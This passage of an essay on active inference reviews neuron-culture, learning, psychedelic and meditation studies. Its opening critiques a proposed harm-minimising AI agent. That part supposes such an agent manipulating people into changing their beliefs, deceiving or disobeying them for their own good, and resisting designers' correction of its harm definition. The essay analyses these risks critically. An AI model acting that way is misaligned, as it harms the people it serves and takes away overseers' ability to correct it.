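Here d is the data available to the person at that time. An AI system is aligned with the person if its behaviour is probable under the person's model, but they concede that a rock lying still could meet this condition without being helpful. They therefore sketch an agent that predicts how much harm a person will suffer and strongly prefers low harm. It would choose its actions by expected free energy, which would also give it a reason to ask how the person was when it was unsure.

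They present this as a conceptual sketch, since nobody has yet built structure-learning agents that can represent other agents with different models. They also warn that an agent that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good or disobey their orders. They therefore think such an agent's powers should be limited until it understands very well what benefits people.

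Another danger is that the agent could improve someone's well-being, on this definition, by changing their model. Suppose it is helping the forager, which goes hungry two days in ten. It could find the forager more food, or it could persuade the forager, without lying, to adopt model B. If it scores the forager's future well-being by the model the forager will have then, B looks better, at −0.01 nats a day instead of −0.54. The definition refers to the person's model at time t, so scoring next month's well-being by next month's model seems natural unless a designer specifies otherwise.

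The same difficulty affects their argument about obedience. They suggest that a robot that minimises harm would learn to obey people, because disobedience harms them. But harm would also fall if people stopped minding disobedience, and a robot that judged harm to people by their future models could learn to make them stop minding.

Da Costa and colleagues treat the robot's preference for low harm as a hard constraint and let it learn its other preferences from experience. This would stop the robot from drifting as the wall-watching agents did. But if it judged changes by its present model and could foresee their effects, it would also resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in their definition of harm.

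Scoring people by their present models would prevent the robot from talking the forager into hunger, but it could be too conservative. Suppose a smoker asks for help quitting cigarettes. Under her present model, a day without them is surprising, so a robot that looked only at that preference would hand her a cigarette. To help her, it would also need to know that she wants to stop wanting them, so her model would have to include preferences about her own preferences. The forager's model A has no such preferences, because it contains only "fed" and "hungry".

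## What experiments on cells, brains and people show

The forager and the smoker are simple examples, and their models contain whatever is needed to make the argument. Researchers studying real neurons and people have to infer the model from behaviour, and a rival theory may explain the same behaviour equally well. The experiments are also evidence about the process theories, not about the free-energy principle itself.

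### Neurons that separate two sources

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) gave neurons in a dish a simple version of the problem a listener faces when following one voice in the mixture of sounds at a noisy party. They grew cortical cells from rat embryos over 64 electrodes. Two hidden sources were each on or off at random every second, and 32 of the electrodes delivered a mixture of them. Half of these electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 otherwise, while the other half did the reverse. Each electrode gave a pulse whenever the source it was copying was on.

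When source 1 was on, an average of 14 of the first 16 electrodes gave a pulse, and when it was off, only 2 did. A neuron could detect source 1 by adding up the pulses from those 16. But the electrodes were in random positions, so the network had to learn which ones belonged together. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which this kind of learning depends on, weakened the effect.

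*Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* had already reported this kind of learning, and *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (Isomura and Friston, 2018) had compared the responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The 2023 work went further by predicting the learning in advance.

1. The researchers fitted a simple network model to the responses from the first 10 sessions.
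2. They rewrote the network's cost function as a variational free energy. In this translation, neural activity stands for beliefs about the sources, connection strengths for the model's parameters, and firing thresholds for the prior probability that a source is on.
3. They calculated how the connections would change over the next 90 sessions if they followed the slope of that free energy downwards, without using any more recordings.

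In 30 experiments, the predicted connection strengths stayed within 4% of those estimated from the recordings, and the method predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100.

The 4% error is less impressive than it sounds because it is a squared error divided by the squared size of the strengths, which allows a typical error of up to 20%. Its value as evidence also depends on how much the strengths changed. If they all started at 0.5, then half rose to 0.6 and half fell to 0.4, a forecast of no change would have an error of only 3.8% by the same measure. The strong correlation that Isomura and colleagues report between predicted and estimated strengths is better evidence, since a forecast of no change wouldn't normally produce it. But they estimated the "observed" strengths by fitting the same network model, so the comparison is partly circular.

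The researchers also tested the translation with drugs. In simulations, a network with a prior of 0.5 for each source learned to separate them, while networks with priors of 0.2 or 0.8 did much worse. Diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, and bicuculline, which makes them more excitable, both disrupted learning in the dish. This fits the idea that firing thresholds encode the prior, but it also fits the simpler idea that neurons that hardly respond, or respond to nearly everything, have trouble becoming selective.

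A Hebbian model would predict exactly the same learning. The network's learning rule is Hebbian, meaning that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, with an added term that keeps activity within a normal range. Its cost function is mathematically identical to the free energy, so the rule gives the same forecasts without any reference to Bayesian inference. Isomura and colleagues treat this equivalence as a strength because it lets them infer a generative model from the recordings. But it also means that accurate forecasts can't favour free energy over Hebbian learning. A reward-learning model would not predict the result, since the neurons received no reward.

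The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the study "the most direct evidence yet" that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference. The study is good evidence that this learning rule fits these cells. Whether what the cells do counts as inference depends on whether the Bayesian description eventually predicts something the Hebbian one doesn't.

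### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, let cultures of human or rodent neurons influence their own input by controlling the paddle in a simplified game of Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable burst of stimulation after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss.

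If neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball. Rallies became longer within about five minutes, and cultures that didn't get this feedback didn't improve in the same way. The cultures that got it still played poorly, but their behaviour changed in the direction active inference predicts.

A reward-learning model would predict the same if random stimulation works as a punishment. Another explanation involves neither prediction nor reward. Random stimulation could disrupt the pattern of activity that led to the miss, while a brief regular burst leaves it intact. The network would then keep changing until it reached a pattern that led to fewer disruptions. To separate these explanations, researchers could make the stimulation after a miss entirely predictable while keeping its duration and strength the same. An agent that minimised only surprise would have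 no reason to avoid it.

Researchers also disputed the use of the word "sentience". Kagan and colleagues used it to mean responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require feelings. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci and many other researchers objected that the experiment doesn't justify such terms. They seem right about the ordinary meaning of "sentience", since longer rallies aren't evidence that the neurons feel anything, but the result about learning doesn't depend on the word.

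The experimenters chose what counted as success for the cultures. They delivered noise after misses, and if they had delivered it after hits instead, the same process would presumably have taught the neurons to avoid the ball.

### An abstract rule in the frontal cortex

Animals can learn a rule in one place and apply it in another. El-Gaby and colleagues trained rodents to collect rewards from four places in a maze in a repeating order, A, B, C, D. The places changed between blocks of trials, but the cycle stayed the same. Rodents that had learned the cycle headed quickly for A after finding D. Many neurons in their medial frontal cortex fired at a particular stage of the trip to a goal, such as halfway, regardless of which goal it was or how far away it was.

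Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, built an agent to explain this. Its lower level represents the maze, which the agent has learned in advance. Its upper level learns the four-step cycle as a schema, an abstract structure that different situations share. A third component maps each step of the schema to a location, so in a new block the agent has to relearn only that mapping.

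After learning the cycle from one block, the agent reached nearly the maximum reward rate in the other 39. An agent without a separate schema, trained beforehand on all 40 blocks, did about as well on average but never mastered three of them. Another version could store several mappings, reuse one when an old block returned, and add a new one when none explained its observations well enough. It still had only one schema, so it could not have learned a cycle of five goals by extending the old one.

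Van de Maele and colleagues compared these simulations only qualitatively with the published recordings. A signal in the agent rises as it approaches each goal, as the activity of the rodents' neurons does. But the simulated signal depends on distance to the goal, whereas the real neurons track progress whether the trip is long or short. The agent also represents goals A to D in the same way in every block. El-Gaby and colleagues did not find neurons that do this in rodents, although other researchers have found them in rhesus monkeys.

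The rising signal doesn't require active inference. In a reward-learning agent that discounts reward by 10% for each step of delay, a location ten steps from the goal has a value of 0.35, one five steps away has 0.59, and the goal has 1. In Van de Maele and colleagues' agent, the signal comes from a term added to expected free energy to steer the agent towards its goal. The signal is therefore weak evidence about whether brains calculate expected information gain.

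Other models can also reuse a structure in new surroundings. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine separates the relations that problems share from their sensory details, and some recurrent neural networks learn how to learn new problems quickly. Van de Maele and colleagues leave the comparison with these models to future research, but they predict that disrupting each of three groups of neurons would cause a different kind of error: in choosing the next goal, in adapting to new locations or in planning a path. If a rival model stored all this information together, the errors would presumably be more mixed.

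### Do people change the structure of their models?

Danaja Rutar and other colleagues had argued that a fixed set of hypotheses must eventually fail. In *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning*, Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues (2023) looked for structure learning in people. They showed 30 participants a square or a diamond and asked them to predict whether a striped pattern would then tilt left or right. For half the participants, a square meant left and a diamond meant right on 80% of trials, and for the others it was the reverse. A tone accompanied half the trials. It was unrelated to the tilt during the first 200 trials, but during the next 200 it signalled that the rule was reversed.

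Rutar and colleagues expected people to learn gradually in the first phase, by adjusting the parameters of a simple model. They expected a sudden improvement in the second phase, when people realised that the tone mattered and added it to their models. Instead, participants learned more gradually in the second phase. The Bayes factor for a difference between the phases was about 17,300, meaning that the data were about 17,300 times more probable if the phases differed than if they did not. Changes in pupil size supported the same conclusion, with a Bayes factor of 930.

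They suggest that participants did structure learning in the first phase, building several models and picking one, and then adjusted that model's parameters in the second. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The large Bayes factors are evidence that the phases differed, but not that this explanation is correct. The second phase also came last for everyone, so tiredness might have contributed to the difference.

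Someone who ignored the tone in the first phase would need a new structure that included it in the second. Someone who had kept a separate record for each combination of shape and tone would only need to change the numbers, but this would be slow if they learned by counting. If they started with counts of (1,1) for left and right, then after 50 squares with a tone, 40 of them followed by a left tilt, their counts would be (41,11). Once the rule reversed, right would catch up with left only after another 50 such trials, which is all the squares with a tone in the second phase. The participants did learn the reversal on average, so they probably gave old observations less weight than counting does.

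PLOS ONE's *Peer Review History* for the study includes signed reviews by two of the theory's leading researchers, Friston and Lancelot Da Costa. Friston wrote that both phases would involve some structure learning, and that the task lacked the moments of sudden insight needed to study it. He thought pupil size was a poor measure of prediction error, because the available evidence links it to precision. Da Costa asked whether the results favoured one account of how people learn models over another. He suspected they might favour free-energy minimisation, but added that Bayesian updating over many possible models is so flexible that it could perhaps explain them too.

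Both reviewers accepted the revised paper, but the revision changed the analysis and the explanation and kept the same task. In the preprint, *Differentiating Bayesian model updating and model revision*, Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues (2022) called the accuracy analysis exploratory and said they had added it after the pupil results came out opposite to what they had predicted. The published paper lists it among the main analyses. Friston had reasonably recommended putting behaviour first, but the accuracy result is still best treated as exploratory.

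### Sudden learning without a new structure

Sudden improvement may not be a sign of structure learning at all. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, analysed an agent whose model already allows for abrupt changes. At each step, there is a fixed probability p that the hidden parameters jump to new values. They proved that exact Bayesian learning then mixes two beliefs:

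new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief updated with the observation) + γ × (initial prior updated with the observation)

The weight γ determines how much the agent resets its belief. It equals mS/(1 + mS), where m = p/(1 − p) and S is the probability of the observation under the initial prior divided by its probability under the current belief.

In the tone task, suppose a participant with counts of (41,11) thinks there is a 5% chance of a change on each trial. She sees a right tilt, which has a probability of 0.21 under her current belief and 0.5 under her initial prior, so S is 2.4 and γ is 0.11. If right tilts keep coming, the total weight on her old record falls to 0.67 after two and 0.16 after four. Her predictions would change within a few trials even though her model's structure stayed the same. Gradual improvement is equally ambiguous, because it could also come from someone slowly becoming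 convinced that the tone matters.

People adapt to the kind of change they expect. If they know that a target occasionally jumps, they move their guess a long way after a large miss and very little after a small one. If they know that it drifts, they treat large and small misses more evenly. They can also largely distinguish a change in the target's average position from a change in how widely it scatters. Participants were told about the structure beforehand, so these results show that people can use the right structure, but not that they can discover it for themselves. A learner with the same fixed learning rate in both situations would not behave this way, but ordinary Bayesian models predict the behaviour without reference to free energy.

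A better test of structure learning might check whether what people learn transfers to new cases. *Structure learning in action* describes a task with two parameters that always vary together along a curve. Someone who has learned the curve has to find only one number instead of searching every combination. In the tone task, a person who relearned the rule for squares and discovered that the tone reverses *everything* should get diamonds right immediately, while a person who kept separate counts would have to learn diamonds from scratch.

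Pupil measurements are unlikely to settle the matter without better models of what makes pupils dilate. In *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"*, children's pupil responses after explicit predictions correlated with a Bayesian measure of how much their beliefs changed, which suggests Friston's doubts about pupils may be too strong. But *How pupil responses track value-based decision-making during and after reinforcement learning* relates pupil responses to a reward-learning model, in which feedback changes the value of a choice. In the tone task, a wrong guess could be surprising, informative and disappointing at once.

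Liakoni and colleagues propose experiments that would separate two of these possibilities. An observation with a probability of 0.01 under both the current belief and the initial prior has a surprise of 4.6 nats, but its S is only 1, so it is no evidence of a change. A bodily response to improbability should be large for such an observation, whereas a response to evidence of change should not.

### Loosening beliefs with a drug

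People sometimes try to make their own beliefs easier to change. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) proposes that psychedelic drugs such as LSD and psilocybin do this by reducing the precision of high-level priors. The drugs act on serotonin 2A receptors, which are common on deep-layer neurons in high-level areas of the cortex. According to predictive coding, these neurons send predictions to lower levels.

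Suppose someone rates her confidence that she is a failure at 80 out of 100, and this belief has a precision of 9. A good conversation provides evidence for a rating of 20, with a precision of 1. Her new estimate is (9 × 80 + 1 × 20) / 10 = 74. If a drug reduces the precision of the old belief to 1, the same conversation lowers her estimate to 50. But a bad experience that provided evidence for a rating of 100, also with a precision of 1, would raise her estimate to 90, compared with 82 without the drug. Reducing a belief's precision makes it easier to change in either direction, whether or not the new evidence is accurate.

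The evidence from brain recordings is mixed. Alamia and colleagues (2020), in *DMT alters cortical travelling waves*, found that the psychedelic DMT weakened waves of activity travelling from the front of the brain to the back and strengthened waves going the other way, even though the participants had their eyes closed. This fits the proposal well if the front-to-back waves carry predictions and the back-to-front waves carry sensory signals. In mice, however, Michaiel, Parker and Niell (2019) found that a drug acting on the same receptors weakened responses to images in the visual cortex, which would be unexpected if sensory signals had simply become more influential.

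In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, Siegel and colleagues (2024) scanned seven people repeatedly before, during and after a high dose. Psilocybin disrupted coordination between brain areas far more than a stimulant did, especially in the default mode network, which Carhart-Harris and Friston place near the top of the brain's predictive hierarchy. But the scans measured coordination, which could fall for reasons other than less precise priors.

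Reward-learning models can explain some of the same behaviour. In *Effect of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) on reinforcement learning in humans*, Kanen and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out which of three images usually brought a reward, and then changed which image did. LSD increased how much people learned from each outcome, particularly from rewards. Lower precision for prior beliefs would have this effect, but so would a higher learning rate in a model with no priors.

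Zeifman and colleagues (2022) tested beliefs more directly in *From Relaxed Beliefs Under Psychedelics (REBUS) to Revised Beliefs After Psychedelics (REBAS)*. They gave eleven healthy people 1 mg of psilocybin and, four weeks later, 25 mg. Participants' confidence in negative beliefs about themselves fell after the large dose but not the small one, and those whose confidence fell more tended to report greater gains in well-being. The sample was small, everyone took the doses in the same order, and the drug's effects are hard to miss, so expectation could explain much of this. The study measured beliefs about the self, so it also doesn't show that psilocybin changes prior preferences.

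### Redirecting attention

Meditation can change precision without a drug. *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates someone who tries to concentrate, gets distracted, notices and returns to the task. The simulated agent has three levels. The lowest represents what the agent perceives. The middle level represents whether the agent is focused or distracted, which sets the precision of perception. The highest represents how aware the agent is of its own attention, which sets the precision of its evidence about whether it is focused.

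In this model, a mental action is a policy that changes the agent's attention instead of its surroundings. The agent evaluates such policies by expected free energy, as it would a movement. When it is less aware of its own attention, its mind wanders for longer before it notices and refocuses. This is a clear account of how an agent could deliberately alter part of its own predictive model, since attention adjusts precision, which is one of that model's parameters.

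The simulation doesn't show that meditators' brains work this way, though. A reward-learning agent that could observe its own attention and earned a reward for staying focused would probably behave similarly. Experimenters would need more specific evidence to favour active inference over reward learning, such as people checking their own attention just when the check would be most informative.

### Who decides on the change?

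In the meditation model, the modellers give the agent a preference for focus and let it choose when to refocus. Refocusing changes the agent's precision but not that preference, so the agent can judge the result by the same standard before and after. The present-model rule and the successor rule would therefore give the same answer.

A person decides to take a psychedelic but doesn't decide which of her beliefs it will change. That depends on what she experiences and perhaps on what a therapist says while her beliefs are easier to change. If she wants to stop thinking of herself as a failure and then does stop, she will probably approve of the change both beforehand and afterwards.

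Suppose that a religious woman takes psilocybin for depression, recovers, and loses her faith. Before the treatment, she would have considered this a terrible loss, but now she is content and doesn't miss it. A trial that measures well-being with a questionnaire four weeks later records an improvement, because she fills it in after she has changed. To find out whether she would have chosen this outcome, researchers would have to ask her before the first dose which commitments she was willing to lose.
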